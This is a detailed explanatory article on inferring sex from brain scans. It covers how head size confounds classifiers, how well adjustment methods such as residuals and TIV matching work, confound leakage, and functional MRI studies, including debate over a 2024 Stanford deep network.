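The researchers then tested the same classifier on 322 people chosen so that the men and women had similar TIVs. Accuracy fell to 79.2%. Such a sample contains many women with large heads and men with small ones, and size misleads the classifier about them. Since size could no longer help overall, an accuracy well above 50% also shows that the classifier had learned something other than size.

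This bias can distort research on transgender people. Some earlier studies trained classifiers on cisgender people, whose gender identity matches their recorded sex, and found lower accuracy for transgender people, in one case 61.5% compared with at least 93% for cisgender people. Some researchers have suggested that transgender people's brains differ from those typical of their recorded sex. Wiersch's team points out that a classifier that relies on size would also be less accurate for transgender people if their TIVs fell between the averages for cisgender men and women, as one study had reported.

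In the two samples that Wiersch's team used, transgender people's total intracranial volumes (TIVs) were similar to those of cisgender people of the same recorded sex. The classifier that relied on size was at least as accurate for transgender people as for cisgender people, at 93% against 82% in one sample and 96% against 90% in the other. These findings fit the team's explanation but do not establish that size caused the earlier results.

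### A nuisance or a real difference

Researchers agree that men's brains are larger on average but disagree about what the difference means. Eliot expects such a gap from body size, since men are about 18% heavier and 9% taller. She notes that the 11% difference in brain volume is smaller than the differences for the heart (17%), kidneys (19%) and lungs (23%). She thinks the important question is whether particular structures are larger in proportion to the rest of the brain.

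Body size seems to explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, a study of 5,216 UK Biobank participants, found that adjusting for height reduced the effect sizes for overall and subcortical volumes by 71% on average. Men still had larger volumes in every subcortical structure except the nucleus accumbens. DeCasien and colleagues cite a later study of about 40,000 people in which height and weight together did not account for the difference in total brain volume. *Sex Differences in Human Brain Structure at Birth* found that newborn boys also had larger volumes in all regions, even after adjustment for birth weight.

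These findings count against the view that the gap is only a by-product of height and weight. Body size more broadly could still explain it, because height and weight only roughly measure the muscle and other tissue that the nervous system serves. But even a difference due entirely to body size would be a real sex difference. The blue ink in the earlier example of the left-handed pupils was an accident of seating, whereas sex influences brain size, so removing size from the data removes part of what distinguishes men's brains from women's.

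Whether to remove the effect of brain size depends on the purpose. Ebel's team, which is interested in the brain's internal structure, calls size a "nuisance variable". DeCasien and colleagues give a biological reason for focusing on structure. Many functions depend on particular parts of the brain, so differences in behaviour are more likely to be linked to those parts than to total size. Birds that store food, for example, have a larger hippocampus relative to the rest of the brain than birds that do not.

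The skull outlasts the brain, so its internal volume is useful evidence of sex for forensic examiners if the cutoff suits the population. However, an error rate of about 18% is too high to identify sex from volume alone.

A hospital that deletes the sex column from a table of brain measurements may still reveal patients' sex if it leaves TIV in. TIV gives no clue for someone at the cutoff. But with the spread in Sanchis-Segura's sample and equal numbers of men and women, someone 50 ml above the cutoff has a 69% chance of being a man, and someone 150 ml above it has a 92% chance. More than a third of people are at least 150 ml above or below the cutoff. Deleting the TIV column as well would give limited protection if the raw regional volumes remained, because some of them track TIV closely. For example, TIV explained 74% of the variation in the volume of the right fusiform gyrus.

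## What remains when brain volume is removed

To find out whether men's and women's brains differ in anything besides size, researchers can adjust the measurements to remove the effect of total intracranial volume (TIV), or compare only men and women with the same TIV. Accuracy depends heavily on the method. Classifiers have labelled only about 60% of people correctly after some adjustments, but more than 92% when the men and women had equal TIVs.

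### Formulas for adjusting a measurement

Suppose the volume V of a brain region is proportional to TIV^0.7, and the region measures 10 ml in a head with a TIV of 1,400 ml. In a head with a TIV of 1,600 ml, it will measure 10.98 ml, or 9.8% more. This difference is due entirely to head size, so a good adjustment should remove it. The table applies three common adjustment formulas.

| Method | Formula | 1,400 ml head | 1,600 ml head |
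|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | V | 10.00 ml | 10.98 ml |
| Proportions | V / TIV | 0.714% | 0.686% |
| Power-corrected proportions | V / TIV^b, with b = 0.7 | 0.0628 | 0.0628 |
| Residuals | V − b(TIV − mean TIV), with b = 0.0049 and a mean of 1,500 ml | 10.49 ml | 10.49 ml |

Dividing by TIV makes the region look about 4% smaller in the larger head. The power-corrected method, which Liu and colleagues proposed, avoids this by first estimating the exponent b, the slope of a line fitted to log V against log TIV. The residuals method fits a straight line to V and TIV themselves, then uses the slope to work out what each person's region would measure if that person had an average TIV.

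Researchers can also include TIV as a covariate, which means fitting an equation such as:

V = a + b × TIV + c × sex

Here c is the estimated difference between men and women with the same TIV. The equation works for comparing groups, but a classifier can't use it because it requires the person's sex. Giving the classifier TIV as an extra input wouldn't help either, because, as *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out, that would supply the information the researchers want to keep out of the prediction.

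In TIV matching, researchers select men and women so that both groups have the same distribution of total intracranial volume (TIV). They don't have to adjust any measurements or assume how the size of each region varies with head size. However, the matched sample is smaller and lacks most of the men with the largest heads and most of the women with the smallest.

### Tests of the formulas on single regions

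Sanchis-Segura and colleagues applied these formulas to their 116 regional volumes. Without adjustment, 114 regions were significantly larger in men on average, with an average d of 1.06. After adjustment by power correction or residuals, only 50 regions still differed significantly. About half of these were larger in women, and no d was above 0.32. A few of the 50 are probably false positives, since about six of 116 tests would reach significance by chance.

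Scaling every brain to the same size with imaging software, as many classification studies do, had much the same fault as dividing by total intracranial volume (TIV). It left 104 regions significantly larger in women and 3 significantly larger in men.

Groups of men and women matched for total intracranial volume (TIV) can be used to test the correction formulas. In *Sex differences in gray matter volume*, an earlier study by the same team, the researchers ranked brain regions by the strength of the evidence for a sex difference. The ranking from the matched groups correlated at 0.72 with the ranking from the residuals method, 0.65 with that from power correction and −0.18 with that from division by TIV. *Marked effects of intracranial volume correction methods on sex differences*, based on a Norwegian population study, also found that division by TIV gave the results least like those of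 a matched group, and it recommends the residuals method.

Brzezinski-Rittner and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2026. They selected 5,647 men and 5,647 women from their UK Biobank data, in pairs with almost identical ages and TIVs. They estimated the sex difference in each brain region within this group, then tried to recover the same estimates by adjusting the data from an unmatched group of equal size. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of estimates, followed by the slope of the line relating them. A slope of 1 means the adjustment preserved the size of the differences between regions, and a slope of 0.5 means it halved them.

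| Measurement | Proportions | Power-corrected | Residuals | TIV as a covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional volume | 0.60; 0.58 | 0.98; 0.63 | 0.98; 0.63 | 0.99; 0.89 |
| Surface area | 0.45; 0.61 | 0.98; 0.66 | 0.98; 0.65 | 0.97; 0.90 |
| Cortical thickness | 0.55; 0.20 | 0.99; 0.54 | 0.99; 0.54 | 0.99; 0.96 |

Using TIV as a covariate came closest to the matched result. The power-corrected and residuals methods ranked the regions in nearly the right order but shrank the sex differences by more than a third. The earlier ranking study could not have detected this, because shrinking every difference by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

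Sex differences remained in the matched group. In *Disentangling the effect of sex from brain size on brain organization* (2025), an earlier UK Biobank study by the same team, matching reduced the differences overall but also revealed differences in both directions that the effect of size had hidden.

### How a fitted line absorbs sex differences

The shrinkage occurs because part of the sex difference in regional volume comes from the difference in TIV. Suppose a region is larger by δ in men than in women with the same TIV, and grows by b for every extra millilitre of TIV. If men's average TIV is larger by Δ, their average volume for the region is larger by δ + bΔ. Ideally, the adjustment would remove bΔ and leave δ.

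The residuals method fits one line to everyone, without using their sex. Since men have both the larger heads and the extra δ, the line becomes steeper than b and attributes some of δ to head size. With equal numbers of men and women, and a standard deviation of s within each sex, the slope is:

b + δΔ / (4s² + Δ²)

Subtracting this line leaves a sex difference of only:

δ / (1 + d²/4)

where d = Δ/s is the effect size for TIV. In the Human Connectome Project sample, where d is 1.86, the method keeps 54% of the difference that exists between men and women of the same head size. In the unmatched UK Biobank group, d is about 1.67 and the formula gives 59%, close to the measured slopes of 0.54 to 0.66. The power-corrected method has the same flaw, because it also fits one line to both sexes, only on logarithmic scales. Adding sex to the equation solves the problem, because the line no longer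 has to account for δ.

The differences that Sanchis-Segura's team found after adjustment are therefore small partly because of the method. By the same arithmetic, an adjusted d of 0.32 would correspond to a d of about 0.6 between men and women with the same TIV. That is still far below the largest unadjusted value, 1.61, so most of the difference in regional volumes comes from head size.

### Classifiers trained on adjusted volumes

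Sanchis-Segura's team trained its 12 classifiers on 622 people and tested them on another 266. Average accuracy on the test set was above 80% with raw volumes, and also with volumes divided by TIV or scaled to a common head size. This is unsurprising because dividing and scaling both leave information about size in the data. Average accuracy was about 60% with power correction or residuals.

The classifiers overfitted the adjusted data. Their average accuracy on the training set was similar to the 84% for TIV alone, but it fell by 22 or 23 percentage points on the test set. Individual results on the adjusted training data ranged from 52% to 100%. The 60% average includes some poorly performing classifiers, so it is not the highest accuracy achievable with these volumes.

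Other researchers have found similar drops. Chekroud and colleagues (2016) trained a form of logistic regression on subcortical volumes and cortical thickness from 1,156 young adults and tested it on 400 more. Accuracy fell from 92% to 70% when they regressed out total intracranial volume (TIV). Sanchis-Segura and colleagues concluded from such results that head size accounts for most of the sex differences in gray matter volume, both in individual regions and in regions taken together.

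### Classifiers trained on matched people

Ebel and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They sorted the SHIP scans by TIV in steps of 10 ml. Within each step, they kept everyone of the less common sex and an equal number of randomly chosen people of the other. This left 1,166 people, among whom TIV did not help predict sex. Logistic regression still classified 92.7% of them correctly, and the convolutional network 88.1%.

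Both figures are about three percentage points below those for the full dataset, but the matched dataset was only about a third as large. To separate the effect of matching from that of sample size, the team drew 25 random, unmatched subsets of 1,166 people and trained and tested the same classifiers on each.

| People in the dataset | Selection | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
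| 3,298 | Everyone | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| 1,166 | Random | 92.2% | 87.3% |
| 1,166 | Matched for TIV | 92.7% | 88.1% |
| 347 | Random | 86.0% | 81.1% |

Matching did not lower performance beyond any effect of having less data, and the matched group's small advantage could easily be due to chance. The classifiers may have made some use of size in the unmatched scans, where larger heads got more "male" scores, but size can't have contributed much. After training on matched people, larger heads instead got marginally more "female" scores.

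Older people of both sexes also tended to get more "male" scores, with correlations of about −0.2. But accuracy was high in every decade of life from the twenties to the eighties.

The contest with the neurologist used unmatched scans, so brain size was available as a clue. He and the program both classified 59 of the 100 scans correctly. The program alone was right about 35, he alone about 3, and neither about the remaining 3. His total of 62 is lower than the 82 or so expected from a simple cutoff on TIV. His result is therefore weak evidence of how visible the other differences are, because he did not make full use of the easiest one.

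### Where the remaining information lies

Ebel's team also trained the classifiers on one region at a time, using the matched people. The table shows the AUC for some of the regions.

| Region | Voxels | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 47,928 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Thalamus | 5,672 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Frontal pole | 13,929 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | 5,816 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
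| Occipital lobe | 28,197 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Insula | 5,510 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Frontal gyri | 44,235 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Whole brain | 426,812 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Every region with at least 1,000 voxels had an AUC of 0.65 or more with both methods. Overall brain size can't explain this result, though it could have explained why Xin's team found every region informative. Logistic regression did much better with the thalamus than with the frontal gyri, which have almost eight times as many voxels, so the amount of data in a region was not decisive either.

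In the opposite test, the team blanked out one region and used the rest of the brain. Accuracy barely changed no matter which region was missing. So even the cerebellum, which is nearly sufficient by itself, is unnecessary. The information must overlap heavily between regions.

In the logistic regression, more gray matter in parts of the thalamus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the lower cerebellum pushed the answer towards "female", while more in the amygdala, the occipital pole and the lower temporal lobe pushed it towards "male". But each weight reflects what a voxel contributes alongside all the others, so a weight towards "female" doesn't necessarily mean that women have more gray matter there.

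### Regression and matching in the same data

Wiersch and colleagues tried both remedies on their support vector machine. Besides the age-matched sample, they assembled a second, non-overlapping sample of the same size, in which each woman's male match also had a TIV within 3% of hers. They trained the classifier on 80% of each sample, with and without regressing out TIV, and tested all four versions on the remaining 322 people from each sample.

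| Training sample | TIV regressed out | Accuracy, age-matched test | Accuracy, age- and TIV-matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched for age | No | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Matched for age | Yes | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Matched for age and TIV | No | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Matched for age and TIV | Yes | 85.7% | 92.6% |

(The paper's own table gives the last version the same label as the second one, which is a mistake.)

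The 92.6% is close to the 92.7% from Ebel's team, although the two teams used different people and different types of classifier. With 322 people, the true figure could be from about 89% to 95%. Wang and colleagues (2012) had reached 89% with 35 men and 35 women of equal brain volume, but they combined anatomical scans with functional MRI.

Regressing out total intracranial volume (TIV) greatly reduced accuracy in the sample with unequal TIVs but had almost no effect in the matched one, as expected if the fitted line absorbs sex differences. When men and women have the same TIVs, a line relating volume to TIV can't pick up sex differences, so subtracting it doesn't remove them.

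Regression overcorrected for head size in the classifier that Wiersch's team trained on the age-matched sample, so the classifier treated a large head as evidence that someone was a woman. In the age-matched test, the women it labelled correctly had significantly larger heads than the women it got wrong, and the men it labelled correctly had significantly smaller heads than the men it got wrong. The team reports no sign that size still biased this classifier, but it was looking for the usual bias, which runs in the opposite direction.

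The age-matched sample is also less typical than it seems. Wiersch and colleagues describe its distribution of TIV as natural, but the test statistic they report for the sex difference implies a d of about 3.0, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 in the Human Connectome Project and UK Biobank. A likely reason is that the team selected the TIV-matched people first, which would have left fewer men with small heads and women with large ones for this sample. Brzezinski-Rittner's team deliberately produced a nearly identical d by excluding everyone in its matched group.

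With a d of 3.0, a cutoff on TIV alone would correctly classify 93% of people, so the uncorrected classifier's 96.9% is less impressive than it looks. Training on such a sample also makes a classifier more likely to rely on size, which may be why this one lost so much accuracy on matched people.

### Why the answers range from 60% to 92%

A simple model shows how much of the disagreement comes from regression. Let s be the effect size for TIV and r the effect size for everything else in the scan, as measured among people with the same TIV. Assume that both follow bell curves and are independent within each sex. After the residuals method, the effect size that remains is:

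r / √((1 + s²/4)² + (rs/4)²)

The first term under the root reflects the part of the sex difference that the fitted line absorbs. The second reflects the noise added by subtracting a multiple of TIV from evidence that did not depend on TIV within each sex.

An accuracy of 92.7% on matched people corresponds to an r of 2.9. If s is 1.86, the formula gives an effect size of 1.26 after regression, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 74%. The same brains can therefore yield 93% with matching and 74% with regression, even if the data and the classifier are equally good in both cases.

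The formula also comes close to published results. For the age-matched sample of Wiersch's team, with an s of 3.0, it predicts 64% after regression, and the team found 61.8%. If s was 1.86 in Chekroud's data and the unadjusted classifier made full use of size, the formula predicts a fall from 92% to 69%, and the actual fall was to 70%. It is less accurate for the regression-adjusted classifier on matched people, where it predicts nearly 90% instead of 73.0%, so regression must also have harmed that classifier in some other way.

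Regression accounts for only part of the gap between Sanchis-Segura's 60% and the results above 92%. By the formula, 60% after regression corresponds to about 69% on matched people. The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the measurements. Sanchis-Segura's team reduced each brain to 116 regional totals, whereas Ebel's classifiers had more than 400,000 gray matter voxels and Wiersch's had nearly 78,000. If one part of a region tends to be larger in men and another part in women, the total can hide both differences.

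Sample size also matters, as the fall to 86% with 347 people shows, but it is not the main reason here. In each round of cross-validation, Ebel's team trained on 64% of the 1,166 matched people, or about 746, only slightly more than the 622 in the study by Sanchis-Segura and colleagues.

A classifier can be highly accurate on people matched for brain volume even if individual regions differ only slightly between the sexes, because many weak clues add up. Reaching a d of 2.9 would take about 94 independent measurements with a d of 0.3 each, or more if their information overlaps, and a full map of gray matter provides plenty of measurements.

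Part of the dispute is about what should count as an effect of size. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines the "true signal" as the information about sex that is unrelated to brain size. Any information that sex and size share counts as confounded, and regression removes it by design. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to credit sex only with what size cannot explain. But it doesn't address the more natural question of whether a man's brain and a woman's brain can be told apart when they are the same size. Matching men and women on brain size is a better test of that, and it usually shows that they can.

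### Whether matching inflates accuracy

Snoek and colleagues raise a serious objection to matching. In their test case, classifying sex from brain scans, accuracy was higher than it should have been when they matched people after collecting the data. Using simulations, they traced this to the selection, which tended to discard people who were hard to classify.

If that had happened in the study by Wiersch's team, the hard cases should have been more common in the other sample. The classifier trained on matched people was less accurate on that sample, at 86.7%, but this may also be because many of those people had heads larger or smaller than any it had trained on. Either way, accuracy fell by only six percentage points. A reasonable estimate for the whole population is between 87% and 93%, far above the results after regression.

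The similar accuracy in matched and random subsets in Ebel's study is weaker evidence on this point. Leftover information about size could have raised accuracy in the random subsets, and the loss of hard cases could have raised it by a similar amount in the matched subsets.

Imperfect matching is a smaller concern. The 3% tolerance in Wiersch's study left a difference in TIV with a d of about 0.06, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 51%. Measurement error could leave a larger difference. Brzezinski-Rittner's team measured TIV with two programs, and within the matched group the two sets of measurements had a correlation of only 0.85. If a tenth of the variation in measured TIV within each sex were error, men would still have about 21 ml more true TIV, on average, than women with the same measurement. This is because a man who measures small for a man is probably a little larger than measured,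 and a woman who measures large for a woman is probably a little smaller. Even so, a cutoff on true TIV would classify sex correctly only about 55% of the time.

Men and women matched on TIV still differ in the rest of the body. In UK Biobank, the matched women were taller than other women and the matched men shorter than other men, but by less than a third of a standard deviation, so the matched men must still have been much taller than the matched women. A classifier that distinguishes men from women with equal TIVs could therefore be detecting features of the brain that correlate with height, muscle or fitness.

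### Leakage through regression

Regression can also give misleading results when researchers fit it to the whole dataset before splitting the data into training and test sets. Snoek and colleagues found that this made accuracy too low, in some cases significantly below chance. The problem disappeared when they fitted the regression to the training set in each round of cross-validation and then applied it to the test set. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which used functional MRI, also found that this procedure gave a better estimate of accuracy on new data. Wiersch's team followed the same procedure, so this error does not explain their low accuracy after regression.

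A different problem can make accuracy too high. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that regression sometimes adds information about the confounder to the data instead of removing it. Suppose a measurement is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in women and 0.51 in men. Regressing out sex subtracts these averages, so women's values become −0.50 or 0.50 and men's become −0.51 or 0.49. The averages are now equal, but every value reveals the person's sex. A decision tree can exploit this because it splits the data at precise thresholds, but a linear classifier can't easily do so.

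To measure the danger, Hamdan's team used the answer as the confounder, so regression should have removed all the useful information. But in a dataset about bank customers, a decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The team then shuffled each measurement among the customers, which destroyed any real link to the answer. The AUC was 0.48 before regression and 0.99 after, so the information must have come from the regression. Across ten datasets, accuracy or its equivalent rose in eight with decision trees, in seven with neural networks and in five with a support vector machine with curved boundaries, while linear models got worse, as they should.

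Leakage also occurred with a realistic confounder. Hamdan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With shuffled measurements, regressing out depression alone produced an AUC of 0.84. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that predictions improved slightly after the researchers regressed out sex, age and education. They concluded that information about these variables had leaked in.

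In the brain studies, accuracy fell after regression, so leakage can't have been the dominant effect. Leakage could still have offset part of the drop, because Wiersch's team used a support vector machine with curved boundaries, and the risk of leakage grows with the number of measurements. If it did, the true accuracy after regression would be below 61.8%.

Shuffling the brain measurements before regression would be a useful check for leakage, but it can miss it. In one of Hamdan's simulations, shuffling did not reveal the information leaked by regression, because the leak depended on how the measurement and the confounder varied together. Matching avoids this risk because it does not change the measurements.

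## Sex from functional MRI

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen instead of the brain's size and shape, so a classifier that uses it can't compare brain volumes directly. This makes it a useful way to check whether classifiers rely on head size to infer sex. However, head size can still affect the data indirectly, as can head movement and the length of the scan.

### From signal to input

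A resting scan from the Human Connectome Project records the whole brain 1,200 times, once every 0.72 seconds, which takes a little over 14 minutes. Software divides the brain into regions and combines the signals within each one. This gives every region a time series of 1,200 numbers that trace its blood oxygen.

Most classifiers work from the correlations between these series. For two regions with signals x and y, the correlation is:

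r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

The sums run over all time points t. The correlation r is close to 1 if the two signals rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers often convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) so that weak and strong correlations have about the same margin of error. The values for all pairs of regions form the connectivity matrix. With 436 regions there are 94,830 pairs (436 × 435 / 2), far more than the number of people in most studies.

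The correlation between two regions' signals does not depend on the order of the time points, so shuffling them in the same way for both regions would leave it unchanged. A neural network that takes the time series as input can also use timing, such as a rise in one region that tends to follow a rise in another.

For scans in which people perform a task, the usual input is activation. Software predicts how the signal would look if a region responded only to the task, then estimates how strongly the real signal follows that prediction:

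signal(t) = β × predicted response(t) + baseline + noise

The activation is β, one number for each region and task. Seven tasks and 360 regions give 2,520 numbers per person.

### How sex leaks into the data

When a person's head moves in the scanner, the signal changes in many brain regions at once. This creates correlations unrelated to brain activity, so if one sex moves more, a classifier can learn to infer sex from movement. Researchers measure movement as framewise displacement, the distance the head shifts between consecutive images. In *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity*, Weis, Patil and colleagues (2019) reported averages of 0.171 for men and 0.164 for women in their training sample. This is a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, and a cutoff on average movement would classify only 52% of people correctly. Men and women could still move in different ways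 that the averages don't capture.

Longer scans give more precise estimates of the correlation between two brain regions. With T independent time points, the standard error of the correlation's Fisher z-transform is about 1/√(T − 3), or 0.10 for 100 points and 0.05 for 400. The real errors are larger than the number of images suggests, because blood oxygen changes slowly and successive images are therefore not independent. If boys moved more during scans, and so lost more images when software removed those spoiled by movement, their estimated correlations would scatter more widely around the true values. A classifier could detect that scatter across thousands of pairs of regions and use it as a clue to sex.

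Keller, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, limited this risk by discarding images with a displacement above 0.2 mm and keeping only children who had at least 600 images left. The remaining scans could still differ in length.

Brain size is harder to exclude. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, point out that it affects the efficiency of brain networks and the balance of connections within and between the two halves of the brain. Zhang and colleagues (2018) could predict both sex and brain volume from resting connectivity, but the connections used for the two predictions overlapped by less than 20%. Lockhart's team cites this experiment as evidence that size drives the accuracy of sex classification even with functional data, while Weis's team cites it for nearly the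 opposite conclusion.

The small overlap is weak evidence against an effect of size. Connections share a lot of information, so two different sets of them can reflect the same underlying variable. Balancing men and women on size before training is a better test.

### One region at a time

Weis and colleagues trained a separate support vector machine for each of 436 regions, using that region's correlations with the other 435. This kept the number of inputs close to the number of people and showed which regions were informative. They trained the classifiers on 434 unrelated young adults from the Human Connectome Project, then tested them, without retraining, on 310 other people from the same project and on 941 people from 1000BRAINS, a German population study.

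| Input | Cross-validation, 434 people | Same project, 310 people | 1000BRAINS, 941 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single region | 75.1% | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Average of the single regions | 68.7% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| All regions together | 74.8% | 70.4% | 51.1% |
| Always "male" | 50% | 50% | 54.4% |

The best region lay mainly in the right middle cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. It ranked first in the training sample and was still at the top in the other two samples, so its scores of 72.6% and 65.7% do not come from picking the result that happened to be highest among 436.

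The last row matters for the German sample, which had more men than women. An accuracy of 60.0% is only about 6 points better than calling everyone male, and the classifier that used all regions together did worse than that. Weis and colleagues suspect that this classifier overfitted its nearly 95,000 inputs. Another possibility is a misplaced cutoff, because the Germans were 63 years old on average, against 29 in the training sample, and were scanned in a different machine with their eyes closed instead of open. An AUC would have distinguished the two explanations.

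The team also reports that the ranking of regions by accuracy was nearly identical across samples, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is hard to believe, because with 310 people, chance alone gives each region's accuracy a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, almost as large as the spread between regions. The paper's more modest correlations for the average differences between men's and women's connections are easier to accept. They were 0.60 between the two American samples and 0.26 between the training sample and the German one, so the sex differences were only partly the same in the older Germans.

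To check for an effect of brain size, Weis's team assembled a sample of 260 people in which men and women had matching gray matter volumes. Accuracy averaged 64.7% across brain regions, 4 points lower than in the full training sample. The team attributes the loss to the smaller sample. This is plausible, but the team did not train on random subsets of 260 people, as Ebel's team did for anatomical scans, so some of the loss may be due to brain size.

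### Three hundred balanced networks

Leming and Suckling (2021), in *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, balanced several confounders at once. They started with 16,970 scans from UK Biobank, some recorded at rest and some during a task with pictures of faces and shapes. Their program sorted the scans into bins by age, intracranial volume and three measures of movement and signal disturbance. For every woman's scan it selected, it also picked one from a man in the same combination of bins. It made the bins narrower until a statistical test no longer detected a difference between the sexes on any of the five measures.

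Because balancing discards a lot of data, Leming and Suckling drew 300 different balanced subsets and trained a convolutional network on each. Every network received the correlations between 116 brain regions in three frequency bands, arranged in its own random order. To classify a scan, they averaged the outputs of the networks whose test sets included it.

| Scans | Average AUC of a single network | AUC of the combined networks |
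|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.850 | 0.892 |
| Task | 0.721 | 0.768 |
| All | 0.801 | 0.846 |

Combining networks helps because their random errors partly cancel. But the single-network figures are better evidence of how well the networks can infer sex without relying on brain size. Each network was tested on scans from a balanced subset, whereas the combined result covers 14,683 scans, or 86.5% of the whole dataset. That many scans can't be balanced for intracranial volume, so any reliance on brain size would have improved the combined result. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.850 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%, and 0.892 to about 81%.

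Men and women with similar head sizes and movement still differ enough in resting connectivity for a network to classify about three in four correctly. However, the networks may have recognised some people from their training data. Most UK Biobank participants who have one of these scans have both, and the training procedure, as described, includes no step to keep a person's two scans together in either the training set or the test set.

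Resting-state scans were clearly more informative about sex than task scans. Leming and Suckling's simplest explanation is that men's and women's brains work more alike when they are doing the same thing. They also suggest that connectivity varies less during a task, which leaves fewer features to distinguish people. Scan length may also contribute, since UK Biobank's task scan lasts about four minutes and its resting scan about six.

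The researchers also tested three well-known brain networks by withholding all connections to them, one network at a time. One was the default mode network, a group of regions most active when a person is not doing a task. For resting scans, the AUC of the combined networks was 0.884 with its connections and 0.875 without them. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, so the information about sex must also be available elsewhere, much as it was in Ebel's anatomical scans.

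### The Stanford network and its critics

Srikanth Ryali, Vinod Menon and colleagues at Stanford University published the most widely reported result in 2024. Their spatiotemporal network used the time series directly as input. Such a network's filters slide along the time axis and combine signals from many regions over several successive images, so they can detect brief patterns that a correlation over the whole scan would average out.

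The team trained the network on resting scans of about 1,000 adults aged 20 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project. In five-fold cross-validation, it was 90.21% to 91.17% accurate, depending on the scanning session, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals*. The team then applied the models to scans from other sessions and to two outside collections, NKI-RS from New York and MPI Leipzig from Germany. They did not train the models further for these tests, according to a figure caption in The Brighter Side of News' *Men and women's brains work differently, study finds*. The whole study covered about 1,500 people.

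News coverage blurred the difference between these tests. GEN's *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization* said the network "could almost always tell" a woman's scan from a man's. Lockhart and colleagues, writing in the journal that had published the study, put the error rate outside the training data at 18%. They add that the corresponding 82% accuracy matches the average for such studies over the previous 12 years. It is well above chance, but it means about twice as many errors as in cross-validation. Scans from another session of the Human Connectome Project are a weaker test than the outside collections, because the people are the same.

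Lockhart's group also objects to a plot in which men and women form two cleanly separated clusters. The Stanford team selected the network's internal measures that differed most between the sexes and plotted only those. The critics argue that such a separation is trivial with millions of adjustable parameters and 1,500 people. This objection is sound, because a network trained to separate two groups will produce internal measures that separate them, and a plot of those measures shows how well the training worked. The error rate on new people is much better evidence of how far men and women overlap.

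The critics' most serious complaint is that Ryali's team never tested the effect of brain volume. Dolan (2024), in *Breakthrough AI model distinguishes male and female brains with over 90% accuracy*, lists checks for head movement, different ways of dividing the brain into regions and different methods of removing artifacts, none of which would reveal an effect of size. The omission matters because a simple cutoff on intracranial volume also achieves 82%.

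Size is nevertheless unlikely to explain the whole result. The network saw only blood oxygen signals, so it would have had to estimate volume from them. If its estimate has a correlation of ρ with true TIV within each sex, then the estimate separates men from women with an effect size of:

d = 1.86 × ρ

Here 1.86 is the effect size for TIV in the Human Connectome Project. Even a fairly good estimate, with a ρ of 0.5, would give a d of 0.93 and an accuracy of 68%. To reach 82% from size alone, ρ would have to be about 0.98, which is implausible for a volume inferred from blood oxygen. Leming and Suckling's balanced networks also suggest that size is not the whole explanation. Size may well have added some accuracy to the Stanford result, but only a size-matched test could show how much.

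Critics have also questioned how Ryali's team explained the network's decisions. The team used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to the answer, and identified the default mode network, the striatum and the limbic network as the most important areas. Lockhart and colleagues reply that a phenomenon cannot both need a deep network with millions of parameters and have a form that scientists can understand. This goes too far, because a complicated network can rely on something simple. For anatomical scans, plain logistic regression did better than Ebel's convolutional network. The critics' stronger objection is that the areas Ryali's team identified take part in so many mental functions that naming them explains little.

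The Stanford team also built one model that predicted cognitive performance in men but not in women, and another that did the reverse. It concluded that the brain differences between the sexes matter for cognition. But a model can succeed in one group and fail in the other by chance, so researchers have to compare the two groups directly to show that the relationship between brain activity and cognition differs between them.

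### Activation during seven tasks

*Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (2026) compares brain activity in men and women using scans of 978 young adults from the Human Connectome Project. Each performed seven tasks in the scanner, including gambling, language and simple movements. In 296 of 360 cortical regions, the difference between men and women depended on the task. In another 14 regions, all in areas that control movement or process touch, women tended to have stronger activity whatever the task.

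The differences were small to moderate. When the team grouped regions with similar profiles, the significant differences had a median d of 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5. The differences were still informative when combined. The team trained the same type of classifier on activation, gray matter volume and behavioural measures.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task-specific activation, all seven tasks | 88% |
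| Activation during gambling alone | 79% |
| Activation during language alone | 79% |
| Activation during movement alone | 61% |
| Activation in the 14 task-independent regions | 62% |
| Regional gray matter volume | 86% |
| Regional volume, total gray matter regressed out | 65% |
| Behavioural measures | 91% |
| Behavioural measures without grip strength | 76% |

The drop from 86% to 65% for volume resembles the earlier results with regression, which removes some real sex differences along with the effect of size. The behavioural result depends heavily on one outlier, grip strength, which has a d of about 2.2 and could classify 86% of people correctly by itself.

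The team chose the regions and behavioural measures using everyone in the dataset, including the people it later held back for testing, which can inflate accuracy. When it chose regions from UK Biobank instead, the results were almost identical, but this check covered only the anatomical measures because no other large dataset has this set of tasks. The 88% accuracy is probably inflated only slightly, because the selection kept 82% of the cortical regions, which left little room for favouring regions that looked good by chance.

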